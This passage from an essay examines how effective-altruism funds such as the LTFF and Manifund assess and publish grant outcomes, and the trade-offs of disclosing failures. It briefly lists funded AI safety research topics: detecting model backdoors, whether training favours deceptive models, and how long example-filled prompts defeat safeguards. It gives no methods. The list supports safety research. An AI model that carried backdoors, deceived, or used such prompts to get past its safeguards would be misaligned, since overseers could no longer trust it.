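- It could use a lot more money.
- The team knew of no clearly better option for donors in this field.

None of these judgments is about the grants' results. Most of the grants can disappoint even when the applicants are promising and the process is sensible, and a fund can be the best available option because there are few alternatives.

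The team also wanted the LTFF to answer applicants faster and to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning". The team attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty in expanding its staff to keep up with applications.

The researchers had little time to trace outcomes. They spent about ten working days (80 hours) on each organisation they evaluated, including planning and correspondence. If they had done nothing else in that time, they could have checked 20 LTFF grants at four hours each.

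As part of the same project, Townsend (2023, *Evaluation report*) examined a comparable fund run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Townsend explained that results in this field are hard to judge because experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, researchers can seldom trace a particular effect to a particular grant, and there are no widely accepted measures of success.

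Townsend checked the results of one older Longview grant. Longview had recorded concrete forecasts of what the grantee would achieve in the following years. It had written two follow-up documents but hadn't comprehensively assessed whether the forecasts came true. Townsend, who already knew the grantee's work, compared the forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level Longview predicted. One grant proves little about Longview's record, but the case shows how much easier an outside review is when the grantmaker has written down what it expects and the reviewer doesn't have to guess, as Sempere did with the fund's managers.

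Longview made fewer and larger grants than the LTFF, so it could spend more time on each. Townsend thought Longview had less room to improve its processes, but didn't conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund and planned to split the money equally between them.

It also had a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can and EA Funds were then both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can acknowledged this, but said the team was under no pressure to recommend EA Funds and hadn't held back from pointing out where it could improve. The published criticisms partly support this. Still, a donor should probably give the favourable verdict a little less weight than one from an unconnected organisation.

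The recommendation didn't pass to the LTFF's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which has different managers. Giving What We Can writes on its page about the fund that it intends to evaluate it once there are enough grants to review, most likely in early 2027. Few of those grants will have finished by then, so this evaluation will probably also have to focus on how the managers choose projects.

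### The claim that nobody had assessed the grants

In the discussion of the video game, a commenter repeated a finding from their entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. They had written that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million in donations and made hundreds of grants but had "never published any post-grant assessments". The commenter was almost certain that there had been no retrospective analyses since.

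Another commenter mentioned Sempere's review, which was already a year old at the time of the contest. The first commenter hadn't known about it but replied that a review of about two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall picture.

The 2022 statement seems to be correct as worded, because Sempere, who had assessed some of the grants, didn't work for EA Funds. But it could have misled readers into thinking that nobody had assessed any of them. By 2024 it also needed a small correction, because the LTFF's payout reports had described the results of about 11 grants. EA Funds still appears to have published no systematic assessment of its own.

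Giving What We Can made a similar claim when it announced its evaluations in November 2023, writing that there had previously been no independent evaluations of evaluators' work. It may have meant evaluations of whole organisations, which would exclude Sempere's review. But the review was easy to overlook, even for people who cared about the subject.

In the 2024 discussion, an EA Funds manager wrote that the organisation had commissioned some retrospective evaluations but had been unhappy with the results. The manager was looking for a better approach and thought this should be a priority for the next half-year. They wanted to review the main types of grant separately, including technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and programmes that bring new people into these fields. Such reviews would have answered many of the questions that Sempere's review of 23 grants couldn't, but EA Funds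 doesn't appear to have published any before it closed the LTFF in August 2026.

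## How Manifund's regrantors track their grants

Each Manifund project has a public page with the proposal and the regrantors' reasons for funding it. The grantee can post updates there, and anyone can ask how the work is going. This makes outside review much easier than it was for LTFF grants, where grantees sent their progress reports to the fund privately, so outsiders had to search the web for results. Someone still has to write the updates and judge them.

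### From budget to grant

When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Most of the money came from one anonymous donor. Regrantors could approach people directly or choose from proposals posted on the site. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation.

The regrantors were volunteers. In the comments on the launch post, Ozzie Gooen suggested that Manifund hire someone to support all of them, whose work would include following up with grantees and doing simple evaluations. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, was open to the idea. Later that year, Manifund (2023) said in a funding proposal that it wanted to hire a full-time grantmaker to evaluate grants, assess regrantors and handle public communications. Only two people ran Manifund at the time, and Chen spent about 30% of his working time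 on another company.

According to Manifund, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026. The average grant was about $15,000, less than half the LTFF's average. Of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, 82 were for less than $10,000. Some paid only for a student's trip to a conference, and four hours of follow-up would be excessive for a $500 travel grant.

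Regrantors have little time for follow-up. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) suggests they spend at least five hours a month meeting people, researching grants, following up with grantees and supporting them. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants in fifteen months. At that minimum, he would have had about two hours for each grant, including the time to find and research it.

### Updates on the project pages

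Manifund's published regranting rules cover eligibility, conflicts of interest and what becomes public, but they don't cover progress reports. When a project ends, the grantee can close it on the site with a short form about the results, any major changes from the proposal, and how they spent the money.

Grantees put very different amounts of effort into their updates. The AI safety researcher Lucy Farnik wrote that she had meant an earlier update to be her last but had forgotten to close the project, and that all the money had gone towards her salary.

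Another independent researcher posted a much fuller account on Manifund. The project had produced a surprising result about how language models represent the letters in a word, but the two posts about it attracted little interest, and some colleagues thought the slow progress meant the researcher might need to change direction. The researcher didn't feel able to claim that the work had advanced the field much. Funders need this information when deciding whether to renew a grant, and posting it on Manifund makes it available to every other funder too.

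The AI safety research group Timaeus was also frank about a grant for four projects. It had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, or 12%. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) gives these results:

- For a project on new safety tests, Timaeus did some research that it never published, partly because other researchers had reached some of the key ideas independently. Some of the rest went into a paper with other funding.
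- It didn't build a planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers in a model). Somebody else completed a similar project successfully.
- Its work on whether training favours simple but deceptive models led to a position paper and contributed to a conference paper.
- It didn't do a planned study of how long prompts full of examples can defeat a model's safeguards, though it studied related questions.

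Timaeus received so little of the money it had asked for that it could hardly have done everything it had proposed. The report's main weakness is that it came more than a year after the funded work stopped, so a regrantor considering another grant to Timaeus in 2025 would have had to ask for this information privately.

Anyone can ask a grantee for an update. One user, Michael Dickens, asked on Manifund's site whether a project had public results yet. Such questions cost Manifund nothing, but they depend on somebody remembering the project, and people easily forget small grants, such as $3,000 to an unknown student.

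Manifund's public dashboard of grants doesn't show outcomes, and Manifund doesn't appear to have published how many grantees posted a final report. Someone could count the reports by opening all 201 project pages, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

Regrantors sometimes report on earlier judgements when they give more money. In April 2026, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. He wrote that his original comment on one of its leaders had held up well, and that colleagues had heavily influenced his updated view.

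### Becker's review of his own grants

Becker had reviewed his own first eight grants, totalling $51,000, after about five months as a regrantor. He dated them to the second half of 2022, but this must be a mistake, because the programme began in 2023 and Manifund (2026) dates one of the grants to October 2023. The grants ranged from $1,500 for an explainer about a Chinese cybersecurity agency to $17,550 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

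He estimated that the work should have taken 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, but he spent longer because he enjoyed it and wanted the practice. The estimate comes to about seven hours per grant, including time on projects he turned down. He didn't say how much of that time went to follow-up.

Becker still stood by most of his decisions, and his confidence had grown as he saw that his peers valued his judgement. Other regrantors had endorsed his reasoning or deferred to it on four of the projects. He had seen only one person donate to regrantors' budgets, and that person had given most of the money to Becker's. He had been the first donor to nearly all of his grantees, and most of them later received significant funding from others.

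None of this is evidence about what the grantees produced. That gap is understandable after five months, but a project can be popular with funders and still achieve little. If other regrantors deferred to Becker, their support also added little independent evidence that he was right.

Judging grants by later funding can also underrate a good grant if the review happens too early. Becker named ChinaTalk as the notable exception among his grants because it hadn't yet attracted much other money. By 2026 it had five full-time staff and funding from several other organisations, including Coefficient Giving, and Manifund counted it among the programme's greatest successes.

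Becker was more critical of his own methods. He had expected his large professional network to bring him good opportunities, but only one of his eight grants came from asking it for recommendations. Another, $7,200 for Robert Long to research whether AI systems could be conscious, came from private knowledge he already had. Becker considered it by far his best grant. It paid for five weeks of work, and Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.

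Becker wrote that backing him after that grant meant betting on his taste rather than his private information. He worried that regrantors' first grants would look unusually strong because each regrantor knows of only a few good opportunities. If that is right, a regrantor's next $100,000 will probably do less good than the first, even if their judgement is excellent.

Before there were any results to follow up, publishing his reasons also made Becker question his choices more carefully than he had with his own donations. He didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers.

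### Grants that Manifund liked less

Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed six past grants for Manifund and described the verdicts as low-confidence. Three were favourites: the first grants to Timaeus, the grants to ChinaTalk, and $9,000 towards an overview of AI safety research in 2024. The other three, worth $550,000 together, seemed less suited to regranting:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new test of AI capabilities. The details were confidential, Epoch already had major funders, and Richardson worried that such tests could speed up AI development.
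- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought donors who wanted to support his organisation could do so directly.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

Richardson didn't claim that any of these grants had failed. Hendrycks disputed the publishing project's inclusion, partly because it had launched only two weeks earlier. Gleave still supported his grant and said that SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Chen added that Manifund wasn't calling the grants bad and that some of the grantees deserved much more funding. The review is therefore better evidence of which grants Manifund would rather leave to other funders than of which ones went wrong.

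The most useful evidence about results comes from the discussion of a favourite grant. The research overview got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared because Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant knowing this outcome, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who had funded it, was less sure the grant was particularly good.

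Chen noticed that each of the three poor fits was a large grant from one very busy regrantor to an organisation with plenty of other money. He warned against treating this as a rule, but said Manifund was spreading its 2025 money across more regrantors with smaller budgets. Only four of the 146 grants that followed were for about $100,000 or more, but they accounted for a quarter of the money.

### The Timaeus valuation

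By 2026, Manifund was arguing in its fundraising post that one early grant was enough to justify the whole programme. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200 to begin studying developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding a neural network by observing how structure forms inside it during training. Manifund values this stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had regranted in total.

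Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) explains the calculation, which treats Timaeus like a start-up and its donors like investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits 20% of that to Timaeus, which it considers conservative because about half the founding team came from there. The growth since 2023 is then

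$$\frac{0.2 \times \$160{,}000{,}000}{\$599{,}700} \approx 53$$

and 53 times $143,200 is about $7.6 million. Manifund states two key assumptions. It treats all the donations in a year as one funding round, and it assumes that donors receive the same share of the project's "impact equity" each year. Impact equity is an imaginary share in the good that a charity does, so if $599,700 bought 10% of Timaeus in 2023, $32 million bought another 10% in 2026.

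The calculation leaves out dilution. When a start-up issues new shares to later investors, the early investors own a smaller part of the company. After its first round in 2023, Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If donors in each of those later years had received 20% of the project in new shares, the 2023 donors would have kept $0.8^3$, or 51%, of their original stake. The table shows how the value of Manifund's stake depends on dilution and on the credit given to Timaeus.

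| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Value with no dilution | Value with 20% dilution a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

Using Manifund's 20% figure, the stake is worth less than the $5.2 million after dilution. Manifund's figure would hold if later donors had bought existing shares from the founders, but start-ups don't usually raise money that way. The claim that this one grant repaid the whole programme is therefore quite sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check, because nobody sold any shares.

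A bigger problem is that the $160 million is money Resolution will spend on research, most of which it hasn't done yet. If the research turns out to be useless, Manifund's calculation would still count the first grant as a great success, even though the $160 million could have gone to better projects. The size of the grant does show that a large funder with expert staff thinks highly of the team, which is evidence in Timaeus's favour. But it is one funder's forecast, and if Coefficient Giving had given $16 million instead, Manifund's stake would be worth a tenth as much.

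It is also unclear how much of the later money depended on Manifund. Timaeus had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave it $455,000 that autumn. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, and that Manifund had mainly helped it start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, agreed about the earlier start but was "pretty sure" that the public support from Manifund's regrantors had helped it win the later grants.

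If Hoogland is right, Manifund deserves some credit for the later funding, but that funding is weaker evidence that the regrantors chose well, because their endorsement helped persuade the next funder. Something similar happened within Manifund. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and Rachel Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement.

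One could also measure Manifund's contribution by asking what would have happened without it. If there was a 16% chance that Timaeus would never have started without the regrantors, their grants were responsible for about $5.2 million of the $32 million on average. Manifund's claim looks more plausible by this measure. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund could make the same argument for its own grant, and if every early funder counts this way, their claims can add up to more than $32 million.

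Manifund's 2026 posts rely on the fundraising, but the research itself would be a better test. In their 2023 proposal on Manifund, Hoogland and colleagues promised to find out within six months whether developmental interpretability was a viable research programme. They also expected it to produce concrete new safety techniques within two years. Timaeus's later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, describes the approach as validated, and Richardson agreed, while admitting to only a shallow understanding of it. An outside expert could check both claims by reading the papers.

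### What the list of successes leaves out

One success as large as the one Manifund claims for Timaeus could reasonably persuade a donor to support regranting, provided that none of the other grants did much harm. The fundraising post describes six successes. Besides Timaeus, Long and ChinaTalk, they are the AI safety company Apollo Research, a test of how much AI models know about making weapons and carrying out cyberattacks, and a pair of grants for interpretability tools. The six together received about $740,000, or 14% of the money. The list doesn't cover how the other 86% turned out.

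To help choose them, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to look through the grants and rank the best in retrospect. Manifund thought Cowork did a good job, and used the grants it ranked first to fifth and eighth. An AI agent can read hundreds of project pages, more than a part-time regrantor has time for. But if Cowork relied on public information, it probably favoured grantees who had raised a lot of money or attracted publicity, much as Sempere's web searches could overlook unpublished work. A ranking of the best grants also doesn't help much in deciding what to stop funding.

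Some of the successes had little to do with the original plan. Neuronpedia, which received $2,500, began as a game and changed direction. It now provides tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study how AI models work internally. We can't tell from one good result whether the regrantors recognised a talented founder or were lucky. Knowing what happened to other founders they backed for similar reasons would help.

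Luck also matters when Manifund compares regrantors. The average regrantor has made about 15 grants. If every grant by every regrantor had the same 2% chance of becoming a great success, about six of the 22 regrantors would have at least one and would look like better judges than the rest. Shared grants make the comparison even harder. Four people can claim credit for Timaeus, though at least two of them were partly following Hubinger.

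### Bigger budgets as a reward

In 2023 Manifund argued that bigger budgets for successful regrantors would encourage good decisions, shift authority to people who had performed well, and quantify their track records. Manifund (2025) also compared a new regranting budget to a retroactive reward for good work.

Becker had a budget of about $50,000 in 2023 and gave away roughly $350,000 between April 2025 and June 2026. Manifund praises him for being proactive, following up with recipients, and making early grants to ChinaTalk and Long. The increase looks reasonable, though Manifund doesn't appear to have published an assessment of all his earlier grants, including the ones that produced no results.

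There is less evidence that poor results shrink budgets. In 2026 Manifund wrote that it was happy with every past regrantor, except possibly a joke character, and would love to have them all back. Although it may have chosen them well, it is unlikely that about 20 people are all good enough at such a difficult job to deserve another budget, and Manifund has a reason not to criticise volunteers in public while it is recruiting. It could more easily decide in private not to invite somebody back, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from the regrantor being too busy.

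Donors can also reward regrantors directly, but they may do so before the grants have produced results. One donor, Guillem Lajara, planned to choose whom to support every three or four months based on recent grants and track records. Most grants from the previous cycle would still be under way, so he could judge only the choice of project and the written reasons. To take results into account, he would have to look at grants from a year or two earlier.

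Manifund generally returns any repayment or profit from a loan or investment to the account of the regrantor who made it, so a successful investment can fund the next grant without anyone evaluating it. This works only for projects that can earn money, and a company can repay a $400,000 loan without making AI any safer. Research stipends aren't repaid, so somebody has to read the work to judge whether the grant succeeded.

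In 2026 Manifund also began inviting people with at least $50,000 of their own money to join as self-funded regrantors. They still publish their grants and reasons, but Manifund can't reward or discourage them by changing their budgets, so they have to notice bad outcomes themselves and decide to give differently.

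## Why evaluations of failed grants are seldom published

The LTFF's managers knew of more disappointing grants than they described in public. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives nine disguised examples of what grantmakers had learned about applicants and projects, mostly from Linch's own work at the LTFF. In one, the fund had already paid the applicant for research and received no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. In another, the earlier results were so mediocre that the managers preferred to spend scarce money elsewhere. Linch thought this was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list.

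The managers sometimes used what they had learned about old grants when people reapplied, but other funders often didn't hear about it. Many of the rejected projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors. Some donors told a manager they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and thought they could do it faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. Linch called this adverse selection, because a new funder who picks from unfunded projects gets a disproportionate number that others rejected for good reasons.

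### Harm to grantees

Sempere kept most of his verdicts on the LTFF's early grants private to protect the grantees. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he wrote that some people would find a public evaluation unwelcome, unfair or stressful. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a negative review could lead others to treat them poorly. He assumed that most such researchers had taken a reasonable risk and not acted in bad faith. His verdicts were also fairly speculative, and a wrong one could disproportionately harm the grantee.

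He wasn't sure this was the right policy, so he asked readers of the EA Forum. In *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* (Sempere, 2021), he set out five options:

- publish every evaluation, including the negative ones
- publish all but the most embarrassing, plus the totals
- publish only the positive ones, plus the totals
- publish two, one about a fairly public figure and one about somebody who had given permission, plus the totals
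- publish only the totals

He had chosen the fourth option as the least risky. The third seems kind but would have protected nobody, because the fund had already published the full list of grantees and anyone could have compared the two lists to see who was missing.

Aaron Gertler, one of six people who answered, thought that whether to publish a negative verdict depended on how much the evaluator knew. If a quick search turns up nothing, he thought the evaluator should write that it is unclear what happened, even when the grant was for something as visible as a book, because the author may have been ill. But if the evaluator has talked to the grantee and seen their best results, he thought publishing a negative verdict was fine in almost every case.

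Another commenter objected that silence is evidence of failure, because people usually write about their successes and seldom about their failures. An example with invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose 60% of grants succeed, 80% of the successes leave something online, and only 20% of the failures do. Then the chance that a grant with nothing online has failed is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 73\%$$

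An evaluator who published "failed" beside every such name would mislabel more than one grantee in four. Gertler accepted the inference but distinguished what an evaluator should privately believe from what they should print about a named person. He was much more comfortable judging a whole round, and if seven grants out of ten had nothing online, he would take that as strong evidence that most of the round hadn't worked out. With the numbers above, about five of those seven would have failed, but the evaluator wouldn't know which.

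Sempere's worry about mistakes is a good reason not to publish verdicts based on a web search, but a much weaker reason for the fund not to publish its own, because the fund can email the grantee and ask. His worry about hurt feelings applies even when the verdict is right. One respondent suggested that being one of twenty people in a review hurts less than being the only one. At least one 2019 grantee offered, in the comments on Sempere's review, to have their own evaluation published.

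Leaving these evaluations unpublished can also hurt people. Someone about to leave a job for a six-month research stipend would probably like to know how many earlier grantees went on to find work in the field.

### Consent and confidences

When commenters asked in 2024 about the terms of the grant to Lone Pine Games, an EA Funds manager was uncomfortable disclosing more about the application before checking with the grantees. That is ordinary courtesy, but funders sometimes have a stronger reason for discretion. Linch gave the example of a grantee who doesn't finish a project because of a family tragedy and tells the funder in confidence. He wouldn't share the reason even privately with another funder. The fund can't publish the reason without breaking that confidence, and reporting the failure without it would be unfair to the grantee.

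But a funder can often admit that a grant disappointed it without telling the grantee's story, as the main evaluator of the video game grant did. A commenter called Yellow had argued for this approach under Linch's post. Yellow thought grantmakers should say what their grants achieved, and that a grantmaker who publicly notes that a grant had no impact is being open about their own decision, not attacking the grantee. Yellow would apply this mainly to larger grants and would not publicize an individual's single failure with a small one, leaving them free to try again with another funder.

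This works less well when the grantee's name is on a public list. The manager may mean "we judged this badly", but a future employer who searches for the name will probably read the evaluation as a judgement on the grantee.

Funders can instead share their evaluations with each other privately. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh wrote that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had done this semi-systematically for about a year, though data protection made it hard for most applications. Linch was working on extending the practice to more funders. He thought funders should share judgements of unpublished work, because the next funder can't see that work, but not judgements of published work in a field the next funder understands.

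Yellow thought private sharing could be worse than publication, because a subjective judgement would spread among all the funders without the applicant seeing it. Another commenter was uneasy about grantmakers telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and said he would be happy to share his thoughts publicly 97% of the time. Private sharing may stop a second funder from repeating a mistake, but donors and applicants don't learn anything from it.

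### The funder's incentives

In June 2021, a reader commenting on *EA Infrastructure Fund* (Vollmer, Daniel and colleagues, 2021) asked whether the fund, another of the four EA Funds, planned to assess its finished grants. Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds replied that he expected to do two kinds of evaluation. One would help the managers make better decisions and stay private because it would be explicit about which grantees had succeeded. The other would inform donors about the fund's track record, "especially aiming to find and communicate the biggest successes to date".

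Vollmer gave the private evaluations higher priority, which suggests that he cared more about learning than advertising. But even if the funds had carried out both parts of the plan, donors would have read mostly about the successes, as they do in Manifund's list of its best grants. Commenting on Linch's post, Chen favoured hits-based giving but added that having few bad grants might be better for fundraising. This suggests that managers have little to gain from describing a failure, though it doesn't show that any fund has hidden one to protect its donations.

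Being open can also attract more criticism. At least three LTFF managers answered questions about the video game, and one commenter called the defences of the grant evidence of "rot" in effective altruism. In another discussion, about Open Philanthropy's unpublished analyses, a commenter thought it a travesty that so much good work stayed private. The commenter blamed unreasonable expectations, which make it very burdensome for any one organisation to become more transparent. The analyses contain ordinary human mistakes, and answering every critic takes time from more important work. A fund that publishes its failures may also look worse than peers that don't, even if its grants are better.

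Secrecy can also reduce donations to a fund. After *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (Bergal and Vollmer, 2021) announced that change, one commenter wrote that it made them less likely to give through EA Funds and that, at worst, donations might vanish into "mysterious black holes". Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, replied that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. Another commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to most people, who had no way to assess the managers. That objection seems right, because donors who don't know the managers personally need to see results, including bad ones, to tell whether the managers' judgement is good.

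Linch thought that sharing negative information would make applying to EA Funds less attractive and could put off promising people. The best evidence for this is indirect. In 2021 Bergal said that several people had told the funds they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Zhang, Greig and colleagues report in *May 2022 to March 2024* that 16 Animal Welfare Fund grantees, who had received $1,068,540 (about 15% of the money paid), asked for no public report. But these people were avoiding any public mention, often for reasons unrelated to failure, and nobody appears to have measured how many would avoid a funder that published criticism.

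Economic theory offers some support. *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how people design projects and compete for funding. In the model, researchers and charities prefer less rigorous evaluation than their funders would like once the projects exist. The model covers how strictly funders evaluate, not what they publish, but grantees who dislike strict evaluation would presumably like it even less if the results were public.

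One person who answered Sempere's question thought publication would deter applicants most at speculative funds like the LTFF. This is a serious problem for hits-based giving. A researcher with a 10% chance of solving a hard problem has a 90% chance of appearing in a public list of failures, while someone organising a weekend workshop may have only a 5% chance. If both dislike being listed equally, publication will drive away the researcher first. A fund could reduce this effect by publishing whether people did the work rather than whether the idea succeeded, because researchers have much more control over doing the work.

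Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a website where people post AI safety projects for public evaluation, had a different impression. Most of the applicants Drescher had talked to were eager for public criticism because funders rarely explain their rejections. But people who talk to the founder of such a website are probably less private than most.

Publication could also make progress reports less useful to funders. When a reader asked the Animal Welfare Fund to publish the outcomes of its grants, Karolina Sarek, its chair, replied that publishing individual results, particularly unsuccessful ones, could make grantees less candid and lead readers to draw overly broad conclusions about the grantee or the type of work. She also mentioned a shortage of staff, but the concern about candour would apply even to a well-staffed fund. A grantee who knows that the fund will publish "we abandoned the main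 experiment in March" has a reason to write something vaguer. Some Manifund grantees have posted frank accounts of their own failures, so publicity doesn't always make grantees less candid, but these grantees chose the wording themselves.

Evidence that friendships prevent negative evaluations from being published is harder to find, since people seldom admit to it, though Sempere set aside five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest. Reviewers in a small field probably also hold back because they may later need a job or a grant from someone they have criticised.

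In November 2026, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) asked which grants made by FTX's charitable fund and its regrantors in 2022 had been the most harmful. Young wanted concrete examples so that Lightcone Commons could avoid the same mistakes, but reminded people that their answers would be public and might reveal private information. In the comments, Young said they wanted AI safety to have some system for reporting problems but didn't know how to build one without a chilling effect. Chen proposed an "AI safety court" to judge disputes across the field.

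### What one failure can show

Since hits-based funders expect most grants to fail, readers learn very little from a single published failure, but they can learn more from a pattern. If a fund expects one in five creative projects to go unfinished and six out of ten do, the expectation was almost certainly wrong, because the chance of six or more would be about 0.6%. Readers can discover this only if the fund publishes all ten results, or at least how many went unfinished.

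A fund that describes only its successes can also hide harm. In a comment on Linch's post, Jeff Kaufman pointed out that an investor in a start-up can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can leave the world worse off. For example, a fund might pay for public outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen replied with two imaginary sets of 100 projects to show when careful screening matters. The table gives his numbers, with the totals added.

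| | Great successes | Harmful projects | Projects with almost no effect | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1, worth 1,000 | 4, worth −100 each | 95 | 600 |
| Second set | 2, worth 1,000 each | 3, worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

Chen thought the real world was more like the first set. But a donor who saw only the successes would prefer the second set because it has twice as many, even though it left the world worse off. The donor would learn almost nothing from the 95 duds in each set, while the three or four harmful projects determine whether the fund did any good. So a fund with limited time should start by publishing what it knows about grants that did harm, although those verdicts are also the most likely to hurt somebody or start an argument.

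A fund should also say whether the idea failed or the work never happened. A researcher who reports that an idea didn't work has at least saved other people from trying it. If a fund puts both cases under "unsuccessful", readers can't tell whether it backs risky ideas or unreliable people.

### Funders that have published disappointing results

GiveWell, which researches and funds global health programmes, began publishing reviews of its past grants in 2025. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) explains that staff typically review a grant two to three years after it was made to see how well it met GiveWell's initial expectations. They talk to the grantee and to outsiders, examine the programme's data, and compare a new cost-effectiveness estimate with the original.

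GiveWell staff discussed four of these reviews in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). One covered Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme by the charity Evidence Action that gives people chlorine to treat their drinking water. Early data from Malawi and Uganda had indicated that the programme was reaching fewer people than GiveWell had estimated.

GiveWell's staff admitted that they hadn't always reviewed past grants as well as they should have, and said they had improved because their team had grown. GiveWell was about 18 years old by then, and evaluation is its main work, so the LTFF's failure to publish anything similar seems less unusual.

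Other differences probably helped. Like Longview, GiveWell had recorded what it expected before the results came in. Its reviews are about large organisations, so a finding that a water programme reached too few people doesn't damage one person's career. Its grants are also far larger, averaging over $5 million by an LTFF manager's estimate. A review costing 1% of that would cost more than the average LTFF grant.

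Even so, twelve days after publishing its first two reviews, GiveWell found an error in its estimates for New Incentives, which encourages parents in Nigeria to vaccinate their babies. It rechecked both reviews and published corrections. A charity can survive an error that stands for twelve days, but an independent researcher who is waiting for another funder's decision might lose a year's income. This supports Sempere's view that mistakes about individuals are especially harmful.

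The blogger Scott Alexander's small grants programme is a closer comparison. *Mo Putera's Quick takes* notes that Alexander's report on the results named a project that hadn't worked out, the Far Out Initiative, which had received $50,000 to develop drugs and genetic treatments that imitate the condition of a Scottish woman who feels no pain. Alexander was also disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. So a funder doesn't need a large evaluation department to name a failure or to learn something from a set of results. Naming this failure was probably easier because the project was an organisation with an unusually ambitious goal, whose failure reflects badly on nobody.

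### Partial forms of publication

The simplest compromise is to publish totals without names. In 2021 the commenter DevonFritz asked EA Funds to do this for private grants, with entries such as "$100K was given out last quarter to support the mental health of individuals". Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, though she wanted them to be able to opt out of even very broad categories. Sarek has said she leans towards publishing overall success rates, with details of the most successful grants.

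Reporting totals by type of grant hides individual grantees' results only if each group is large enough. If a fund made only one video game grant and reports that none of its video game grants succeeded, readers can tell who failed. The LTFF made 141 grants in the eleven months to March 2024, so it could have sorted them into seven types of about 20 grants each and reported how many grantees in each group had finished the work. Readers would have to trust the fund's verdicts, but an outside reviewer could check a sample after signing a confidentiality agreement, as people have suggested on the EA Forum.

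A fund could also name organisations but not individuals. Sempere thought that evaluations of organisations and public figures were generally fair, whether positive or negative. One person who replied agreed about organisations that ask the public for money, but was less sure about those that get it from a fund. The larger drawback for the LTFF is that most of its money went to individuals, so this rule would leave out nearly all of its career-change stipends. An organisation with one employee also needs as much protection as a person.

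Asking grantees for permission afterwards protects everybody but distorts the published results. Suppose 40 of 100 grants succeed, and 90% of the successful grantees agree to publication but only 30% of the others do. The fund then publishes 36 successes and 18 failures, so its success rate appears to be 67% instead of 40%. One person who answered Sempere suggested letting grantees veto the publication of their evaluation, while the evaluator would still report whether it was positive or negative, without naming the grantee. The totals would then be right even if most of the failures stayed anonymous.

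It would be better to ask before the grant, when nobody knows how it will turn out. The EA Infrastructure Fund's application form already let applicants ask for a less detailed report, and the fund showed grantees its write-ups before publishing them. A grant agreement could say that after two years the fund will publish one line on whether the grantee finished the work, changed the plan or stopped, and where to find anything they produced. The grantee would see the line first and could add a reply of the same length. Applicants with a good reason could choose to appear only in the totals.

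Some risk-averse applicants would still opt out, so the named results would look slightly too good or too bad, depending on who opted out. But the fund would know how many had opted out before it knew who had failed, and it could publish that number too. It could also set a deadline for replies so that an unresponsive grantee couldn't delay publication, as another forum user, MichaelA, suggested for evaluators who send drafts to organisations. At 15 minutes a grant, writing these lines for all 263 grants from the year to March 2023 would have taken about 66 hours, or 2% of the LTFF's estimated working time, if the managers had already read the grantees' final reports.

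## What cheaper evaluation could and could not measure

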